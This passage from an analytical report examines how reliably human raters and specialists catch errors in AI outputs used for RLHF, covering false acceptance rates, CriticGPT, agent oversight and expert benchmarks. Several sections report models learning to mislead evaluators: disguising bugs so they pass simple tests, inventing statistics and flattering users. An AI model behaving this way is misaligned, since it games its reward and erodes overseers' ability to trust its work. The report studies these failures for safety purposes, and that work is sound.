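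Contractors made the inserted bugs subtle on purpose, and OpenAI's researchers found that requiring a critic to miss them also made them noticeably harder for people to find. Contractors therefore probably miss these bugs more often than ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes. The previously detected bugs bias the miss rate downward, because that set excludes mistakes that no rater had noticed. Measuring a realistic miss rate would require a random sample of ChatGPT's programs in which somebody had found all the bugs, and OpenAI had no such sample.

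OpenAI trained separate models to tell the code with inserted bugs from the original, and the small ones struggled, which suggests that the edits left no simple sign that the bugs were artificial. The critics still caught about 54% of the bugs in the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong.

These weaknesses affect the size of the miss rate more than the finding that the models did better. Both ways of choosing bugs favoured the contractors, who still did worse in both halves of the test. The models' longer lists and fluent writing may have exaggerated their lead, particularly in the preference results, but style alone seems unlikely to explain a large difference in whether a critique mentioned a specific bug.

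OpenAI has not released the programs, because they come from production data, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison. The ChatGPT of 2024 is also out of date. Newer models should be better critics, but they also write code with subtler mistakes. Wen and colleagues found evidence that RLHF can make wrong programs more convincing to evaluators.

### What developers have published since

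No known study has repeated the test with production raters and newer models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a paper on using models to check scientific code, still cites the original test for the claim that trained critics catch more bugs than unaided people.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its rating pipeline. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz had worked on CriticGPT herself, but she and her colleagues were discussing a review tool for software engineers, so the remark doesn't settle whether OpenAI's raters ever received critiques in their daily work.

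The new reviewer can read a whole code repository and run the programs in it. Engineers changed the code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures suggest that many of the comments were useful, but they don't measure how many bugs a person would have missed, because Trębacz and colleagues did not give human reviewers the same task.

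*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged, and people discovered the rest only afterwards. AI agents then reviewed the original changes. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

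Yang and colleagues built their collection so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half, so the 50% catch rate they report for reviewers is a result of that design. The agent's scores on each half are more informative. It found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Human reviewers did worse than the agents on severe bugs but better on problems that make code hard to maintain.

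These reviewers were developers working on their own projects, not production raters. They knew the code and may have spent much less than 50 minutes on a change. Other recent tests with specialists didn't use production raters either. METR (2026), for example, asked four project maintainers to judge AI-written patches. The agents' scores also dropped by up to 25.5% on two large private repositories, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. This lends some support to the 2024 warning about short programs, since a model's lead on a self-contained function may shrink when the reviewer needs to know how the rest of the system works.

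Outside code, the closest newer evidence from a large developer is a Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues. They asked 475 people on Prolific to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. The average person was right 75.1% of the time, the majority verdict 80.6%, and a model that searched the web 87.7%. The model had a considerable advantage because its verdict was the most common answer from up to 50 attempts at each sentence, while people spent less than two and a half minutes per rating on average. The raters had also passed a check for general competence, but had not been tested on fact-checking.

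These raters were less accurate than the model overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest. On those sentences, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the model's 60.5%. When Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict for those sentences and the model's verdict for all the others, accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

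## How often do other paid evaluators accept wrong answers?

The raters in the study by Jain and colleagues judged 75.1% of Gemini's sentences correctly, but that figure doesn't show how often they rejected true sentences and how often they accepted false ones. Accepting a false sentence is particularly harmful in RLHF because training then rewards the error. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer judges correct, and it can be very high even when accuracy is respectable. If a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and a rater approves every answer, she is 75% accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100%.

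Researchers have mostly studied this with freelancers, students and participants on research platforms rather than with production raters.

### Checking answers from a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested evaluators who knew that a model was usually but not always correct. They recruited 192 people on Prolific, each with an approval rating of at least 97%, to answer hard questions outside their expertise. Participants could discuss each question with a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

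In a second experiment, participants read longer answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, which suggests that more time may not solve the problem. A person who expects an answer to be right may stop checking after finding a web page that seems to support it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment, in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both the chatbot and unaided people. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the result is also consistent with people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the chatbot's. That strategy helps only while people know things that the model doesn't.

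Jain and colleagues gave some of their raters a fact-checking assistant and varied how much of its work they could see. The results here cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
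| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Raters who saw the assistant's verdicts and reasoning tended to accept its mistakes, although the researchers had warned them in several places that it could be wrong. Those who saw only what it had found on the web did not. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the gains from assistance were also uneven on 122 items where a model had low confidence. Assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, and people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

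Raters also improved with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. By then the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, made raters less accurate. Production raters who check facts every day may therefore do better than newcomers on Prolific and gain less from an assistant of this quality.

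People also struggle to check agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser. Each person ran three tasks at once in an hour-long session, and could read a log of the agent's steps and take over the browser. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result. On the hardest task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts were wrong.

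These failures don't give a false acceptance rate, because an error that a participant caught and fixed counts as a success. The participants also had more distractions than a rater with one answer on the screen. In a later test, also with 12 participants, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Those who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent than people using the old one. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

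### False acceptance before and after RLHF

The clearest false acceptance rates come from an older experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after training it with RLHF. The models were small versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, far weaker than the models developers train today.

For a reading test, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each judged ten practice items. The researchers kept 35 after dropping the least accurate people, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten after removing those who were careless or appeared to submit ChatGPT's judgements.

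Readers had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct. They saw the model's choice, its argument for that choice, and the passage the question was about. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so readers could only skim or look for key phrases. Programmers had ten minutes per program to decide whether it solved a contest-style problem, and could run it on their own test cases.

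| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Reading | A reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

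False acceptance rose by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming. In one case, readers did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. Reduced effort can't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

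The pay scheme may have pushed all these rates up a little. A programmer who answered "unsure" earned $2. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, so guessing at that confidence never paid less than admitting doubt. The researchers counted "unsure" as disagreeing with the model, so some of those guesses would have turned a rejection into an acceptance. The scheme was the same before and after training, so it doesn't account for the rise.

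In some respects these conditions were better than those of production raters. A reader who judged 20 items an hour would earn at least $30 even if every judgement was wrong, which is close to the top rate for Google's super raters. The three-minute limit matches the shortest deadline for judging Bard's answers, but a rater of chatbot answers doesn't usually have a passage that takes 16 minutes to read. More time would surely have helped the readers. Whether it would have helped the programmers is less certain, since OpenAI's contractors missed many bugs while spending a median of 50 minutes on each program.

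### Why approval can rise without correctness

Raters can mark down only the errors they notice, so training on their judgements discourages noticeable errors. A model can avoid these by answering correctly or by making less obvious errors. The invented numbers below show both outcomes for 100 answers, judged by a rater who catches every obvious error and no subtle ones.

| | Correct | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | Approved | False acceptance rate |
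|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 40% |
| After training that corrects errors | 70 | 10 | 20 | 90 | 67% |
| After training that disguises errors | 50 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 80% |

Approval rises from 70 to 90 in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the ratings can't tell them apart. The false acceptance rate also rises in both, even though the rater in the middle row accepts no more wrong answers than before. A higher rate is therefore weak evidence of a misleading model unless correctness has also stalled. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, correctness barely changed while approval rose by 6 to 14 points, depending on the set-up.

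The programming task shows how this can happen without any intention to deceive. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests. One evaluator declared a program correct with full confidence after it passed all four tests the evaluator ran, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

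The evaluators also tended to look for lines that could crash on unusual input. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. Before RLHF, the model's program looked up the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and the evaluator spotted this at once. After RLHF, the program had no such line and passed all five of the evaluator's tests, but it was still wrong. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on testing.

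On the reading task, the model learned to argue consistently for one answer, whereas earlier it had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. It also became better at inventing evidence. One reader accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less. On the reading task, training didn't reward persuasion, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and readers often chose "unsure". This suggests that most of the rise came from rewarding what people would approve of.

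### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect came from errors in the training code. They noticed that their copy of the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code cut each story so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The model in training therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model, which was given none of the story, couldn't have recognised it. As a result, the model in training could learn little except how to sound convincing.

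Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. In their copy of the original, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, it stayed close to chance and no longer fell. Restoring the stories let the model learn to answer, but the other changes must also have helped remove the original effect.

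Wen's team replied that it had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The team added that truncation is common in popular training software, but accepted that leading developers probably have the resources to avoid it.

The point about the reward model has some merit, because the human readers also had to judge without most of the story. But it doesn't justify cutting the story for the model being trained. A developer wants its model to find the right answer even if its raters can't always confirm it, and would treat the missing text as a fault.

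The criticism casts doubt on how much ordinary RLHF raises false acceptance, but it doesn't affect the results from before RLHF, when people already accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers and about 30% of the wrong programs. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. In the programming experiment, they found milder versions of the same problem, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut off. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in released products trained on user feedback.

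### Which mistakes a model can learn to exploit

Random slips, such as misreading a line, don't favour any particular kind of answer, so a model can't learn anything from them. But if raters trust an answer more when it contains statistics, a model can learn to include statistics, and hiring more raters with the same habit won't help.

The programming evaluators seem to have made many of the same mistakes as one another. Wen and colleagues report that two people's verdicts on a program had a correlation of 0.63, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between a person's verdict and the program's true correctness was only 0.49. If people's mistakes had been unrelated, their verdicts would have matched only because both tracked the truth, and the expected correlation between two people would have been

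$$0.49 \times 0.49 \approx 0.24$$

The actual figure is far higher, so people's judgements must have had something else in common. Much of this was probably a reliance on simple tests. Whether a program passed the two simplest tests correlated at 0.59 with a person's verdict, so this rule, which a model could easily learn, predicted human judgements almost as well as a second human did.

Other studies have found that an answer's style can affect how evaluators judge it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertive wording distorted their reports of errors. Their overall preferences also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number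 of citations, all of which can mask factual mistakes. They described the mental load as overwhelming, which may be why they used features they could assess quickly.

Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, found the same weakness on programming questions. They checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordy. Participants in a user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones in 35% of cases, because the answers seemed comprehensive and well written. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and a current model would make fewer mistakes. But it would probably write at least as fluently, so its mistakes might be no easier to see.

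The evidence on flattery is less certain. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed people two replies to a user with a mistaken belief, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. People preferred the agreeable reply "a non-negligible fraction of the time". The test was demanding because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each agreeable reply and used a reward model to pick the best, so ordinary flattery would presumably fool fewer people.

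*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looks for the same tendency in three large collections of human preferences, including the HH-RLHF comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made before its first release. On average, people chose answers that were somewhat more validating than those they rejected. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. This suggests that raters reward flattery only on some topics, though a model could still learn to flatter on those.

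Not every missed error reflects a shared habit. Saunders and colleagues found that their labelers overlooked most planted flaws when working alone. They then gave labelers criticisms from a model trained on data from the same labeler pool, and they say this made people more careful. That suggests many of the misses were lapses of attention by people who could have recognised the problem. The assisted labelers took only a little longer and edited just 15.3% of the model's criticisms that they used. Complaints about omissions from a summary increased most, and complaints about accuracy increased less. Readers may habitually miss omissions because nothing on the page prompts them to think of the missing point.

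Training raters on solved examples could remove such habits or create new ones. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked seven graduate students in computer science to read a model's reasoning about a harmful request and predict whether its final answer would be safe. The students who studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who saw none. Interviews afterwards showed that they had picked up on irrelevant features, such as the length of the reasoning. Seven people are too few to settle how often this happens, but a vendor could test for it cheaply by comparing its raters' false acceptance rates before and after training.

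## Can hired specialists still judge the best models?

Many of the people in those experiments judged questions outside their own field. Developers can hire specialists instead, and pay some of them very well. But models now outscore specialists on many exams, so a physician or a virologist may no longer be able to tell when the best models are wrong. The evidence comes from specialists whom researchers recruited or consulted separately, and no study shows that any of them worked as production raters.

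### Exam scores in science

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard even for someone with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores. People who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they noticed in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely.

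GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. Comparing this with the experts' 65% is misleading, because Diamond includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those experts scored 100% on it by design. A new specialist would probably score between 65% and 100%. Astra got only about eight questions wrong, so it would very likely still be ahead.

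The 34% score may be more relevant to everyday rating. An English PhD who rates an answer about petri dishes is in much the same position as GPQA's non-experts, but with less time. After half an hour on the web, the non-experts scored only nine points above guessing, so a longer time limit would not help her much on questions this hard.

These scores measure how well people answer questions, and a rater has to judge answers. A rough calculation shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose people either know the answer or guess at random. If *s* is a person's score on four-way questions, the share of answers she knows, *k*, and the chance that she picks the right answer out of two, *c*, are

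$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}, \qquad c = k + \frac{1 - k}{2}$$

A specialist who scores 65% knows 53% of the answers and would pick the right one of two 77% of the time, compared with 12% and 56% for a non-expert who scores 34%. In a real comparison, each answer also comes with an explanation. The specialist's exam score doesn't show whether the explanation is more likely to help her recognise an argument she could not have found herself or to persuade her of something false.

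The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, such as working out why a procedure failed. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when compared with each on the same questions. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 also did twice as well as the experts on the questions without images.

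Newer models have extended their lead over the experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 52% for both Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tied for third among 13 models. It puts the experts' score at 21.1%, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the comparison. SecureBio, which published the test with the Center for AI Safety, has also evaluated an unreleased model that beat every other model it had tested.

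The experts' low scores are weaker evidence about virologists as a group. Virologists helped to write the questions, so presumably somebody knew the answer to each one. A virologist who has spent years growing one virus may know exactly why a culture died, yet fail a colleague's question about another virus. A developer might get much better judgements than the 22.1% score suggests, but it would have to find a virologist who had met the same problem for each answer.

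### When doctors edit a model's answer

Editing an answer is closer to rating it than taking an exam is, because a doctor has to notice what is wrong or missing before she can improve the answer. OpenAI tested doctors' editing with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that it developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Answers earn points for meeting criteria such as accuracy and completeness.

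The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors working alone wrote lower-scoring answers than models from September 2024, but doctors who edited those models' answers improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the doctors' answers.

The first result is good news for RLHF because those doctors could judge the models' answers well enough to improve them, even though their own answers were worse.

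The later result is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that doctors had stopped noticing mistakes. HealthBench scores the whole answer, so a doctor who corrects a wrong dose but also cuts three useful details could get a lower score. OpenAI also acknowledges that doctors don't usually write chatbot-style replies. GPT-4.1, one of the two models that came out ahead, also did the scoring, although The Decoder reports that its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as well as doctors' verdicts matched each other.

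The doctors had better conditions in OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional. *InclusionMed* (2026), which reuses the test, describes 525 conversations between clinicians and a model. The test-taker writes the next reply, which is scored against criteria that physicians developed for that case, with an adjustment for length. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the test, collected replies from physicians in the matching specialty, who had web access and no time limit. The first three scores in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the others from OpenAI's announcement of Astra.

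| Who wrote the reply | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Physicians in the matching specialty | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |

The ordinary version of GPT-5.4 scored only about four points above the physicians, while Astra scored almost 20 above them. OpenAI designed the test, ran its own models on it and took first place, so an independent repeat would be valuable. But the physicians had the advantages that a rater under a timer lacks, and a typical physician probably couldn't write better replies than Astra to questions like these.

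The same project shows that doctors can find weaknesses in models. About a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to make a model fail. They could steer the conversation towards subjects where they expected it to do badly, whereas a production rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question.

OpenAI also had doctors try ChatGPT for Clinicians. They tested 6,924 conversations in their everyday clinical work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder. These doctors come closest to production raters because they evaluated the product before its release, but The Decoder doesn't say whether OpenAI paid them.

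If each conversation counts as one response, the doctors rejected about 28. There were about 56 bad responses (0.8% of all responses) if the doctors caught half of them, or about 280 (4%) if they caught one in ten. OpenAI could estimate the catch rate by planting known errors among the responses, as it did for code in 2024.

### An hour or more per comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to other professions. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into tasks for models from OpenAI and its competitors. The tasks included legal, nursing and engineering work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

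Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to complete each of the 220 tasks that the researchers released publicly. A grader seeing a task for the first time took 109 minutes to assess it, or about 27% as long. The experts estimated their own times, while monitoring software recorded the grading times. Even so, this is a rare test of the assumption that judging takes less work than producing. Careful judging can still take much longer than the 15 minutes that GlobalLogic's raters reportedly had.

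Even with that much time, the graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5. They defined the agreement between two graders with scores *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> as

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

and averaged this over the samples. Agreement was 70.8%. If graders had picked each of the three verdicts equally often at random, it would have been about 56%. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time on much simpler material, though the two measures differ because GDPval gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't.

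An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. It did worse when judging the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. At the time, experts still agreed with one another slightly more often than the grader agreed with them.

The researchers also took cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human expert and asked other specialists to rate how bad its work was. They rated it catastrophic about 3% of the time, which could mean a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. They rated it bad about 26% of the time, and acceptable but weaker than the human's work about half the time. In the remaining 23% of ratings, the second specialist thought GPT-5 had done better than the human. Training on the first verdict alone would therefore have pushed GPT-5 away from some work that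 another specialist preferred.

Presentation also seems to have influenced the verdicts. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1, which stood out for formatting and slide layout, came first overall. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors and other faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A lawyer is right to prefer a readable memo to one full of formatting errors, but the developer can't tell from an overall preference whether the lawyer also checked the law.

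Models have since improved on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons in 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. A specialist could still be a good judge of work that is better than her own. But GDPval compares a model with a person, while RLHF usually compares two outputs from the same model, which are likely to be closer in quality and style. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weakest models, because their work was easiest to tell apart from a human's. The comparisons needed to train the best models are therefore probably harder than those in GDPval.

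### When the answer key is wrong

Comparisons with specialists depend on an answer key or a set of criteria, and specialists make mistakes in those too. FrontierMath is the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of its hardest set, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

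An error in a problem doesn't always make its official answer wrong. If every error had done so, a perfect model would have scored only 58% before the correction, and a developer that used the official answers as a training reward would have penalised correct answers to the other 42% of problems. The true effect was probably smaller. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 set.

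The 59.4% from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified isn't comparable with Epoch's 42%, because OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed. Faulty tests that reject correct programs make any model fail, so they are more common among those tasks than in the whole set.

Both cases weaken the idea that when a specialist and a strong model disagree, the specialist is right. But specialists can still be useful checkers, as the engineers in OpenAI's audit were when they found flaws that earlier human reviewers had let through. Several specialists who know something may be wrong can do much better than one who has no reason to suspect a problem.

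### Code that passes its tests

Specialists can also find faults that an automatic test misses. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this in March 2026. AI agents had written patches (proposed changes to a program) for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of the open-source projects involved reviewed 296 of them and decided which to accept. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers thought their reviews were good.

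METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' scores were about 35 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests before this adjustment, and still about 24 points lower after it.

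Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the original problem. All of them had passed the tests, so training on test results alone would have rewarded them. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they compared agents with human reviewers, as people did better than agents on problems that make code hard to maintain.

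The 68% figure also casts some doubt on the maintainers' judgment, since they rejected about 15 changes that their own projects had accepted. Many of these rejections seem to have been over finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. When METR applied that lower standard to the AI patches, the models' scores were still roughly half what the automatic tests gave them, so fussiness about small details can't explain the whole gap.

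The study has other limits. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer could have revised a rejected patch. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR thought better prompting might solve many of the problems. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so current models may have closed some of the gap. The study still shows that code can pass a test without satisfying an expert.

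### Research judged by people who know the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running the model the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for computing. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

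Both reviewers rejected the papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they drew broad conclusions from small experiments. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

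The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually well placed to notice a weak experiment. They were also co-authors of the study, had their own preferred approach, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this could have biased the reviewers, but think the papers were so poor that the verdict isn't in doubt.

It is less clear that the specialists found any problems a model couldn't. The agents had asked another copy of the model to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the specialists, including that one agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But it listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The specialists were better at saying which problems mattered.

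The result also doesn't show whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too. One of the outside AI reviewing tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, so a developer relying on it alone would have rewarded work that the specialists rejected.

Ordinary expert review is much less reliable than review by someone who has worked on the same question. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A hired specialist with an hour to judge an unfamiliar research report is closer to those reviewers than to the authors in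 this experiment.

### Knowledge that isn't in the prompt

The specialists who still found serious faults often had information that the model had not been given. For example, a maintainer knows her project's conventions and which parts of the program break easily, and a researcher who has spent months on a question knows which experiments are too small to answer it. When OpenAI shortened the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

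A GPQA question contains nearly everything needed to answer it except general scientific knowledge, and models now have more of that than almost any individual. One specialist working alone probably adds little accuracy to the best models on short science questions like these. The same may be true of many medical questions, though nobody has published a test of how many of Astra's mistakes doctors would catch. Professional documents are an intermediate case. Specialists identified some dangerous work by GPT-5, but they disagreed often enough that one specialist's opinion was a weak basis for a reward.

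Contractors who rate a model's answers usually see only what the model saw, which is a problem for AI developers. A physician who rates a chatbot's answer has never met the patient, and a programmer who rates a patch may never have opened the project before. Mercor could hire the maintainers of scikit-learn, one of the projects in METR's study, but their knowledge of the project would give them a special advantage only when rating answers about scikit-learn.

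## Can weaker raters still give a useful training signal?

A developer trains on many thousands of ratings, so a rater who is often wrong can still be useful. Other raters' votes may cancel out her mistakes, the model may learn more from her ratings than she knew, or an assistant may help her rate better than she could alone. Whether any of this works depends heavily on the kind of mistakes raters make, especially whether they make the same ones.

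### Pooling votes

Suppose five raters compare the two /safedir functions. Each has a 60% chance of picking the secure one, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least three of them are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

A majority of 25 such raters would be right 85% of the time. But if the insecure function's tidy comments mislead people, each rater may have only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. A majority of five would then be right 32% of the time, and a majority of 25, which costs the developer five times as much, would be right only 15% of the time.

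Real rating work probably mixes both situations. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups solve problems, proves that voting can't remove errors on questions where a shared influence pushes every voter's accuracy below 50%. In the invented example below, raters are 70% accurate on 80 ordinary questions and 40% accurate on 20 misleading ones.

| Raters per question | Ordinary questions right (of 80) | Misleading questions right (of 20) | Overall accuracy |
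|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 8 | 64% |
| 5 | 67 | 6 | 73% |
| 25 | 79 | 3 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 80 | 0 | 80% |

Pooling raters' judgments helps a lot at first because it corrects most ordinary mistakes. After that, adding raters mostly makes the group more certain of its wrong answers to misleading questions.

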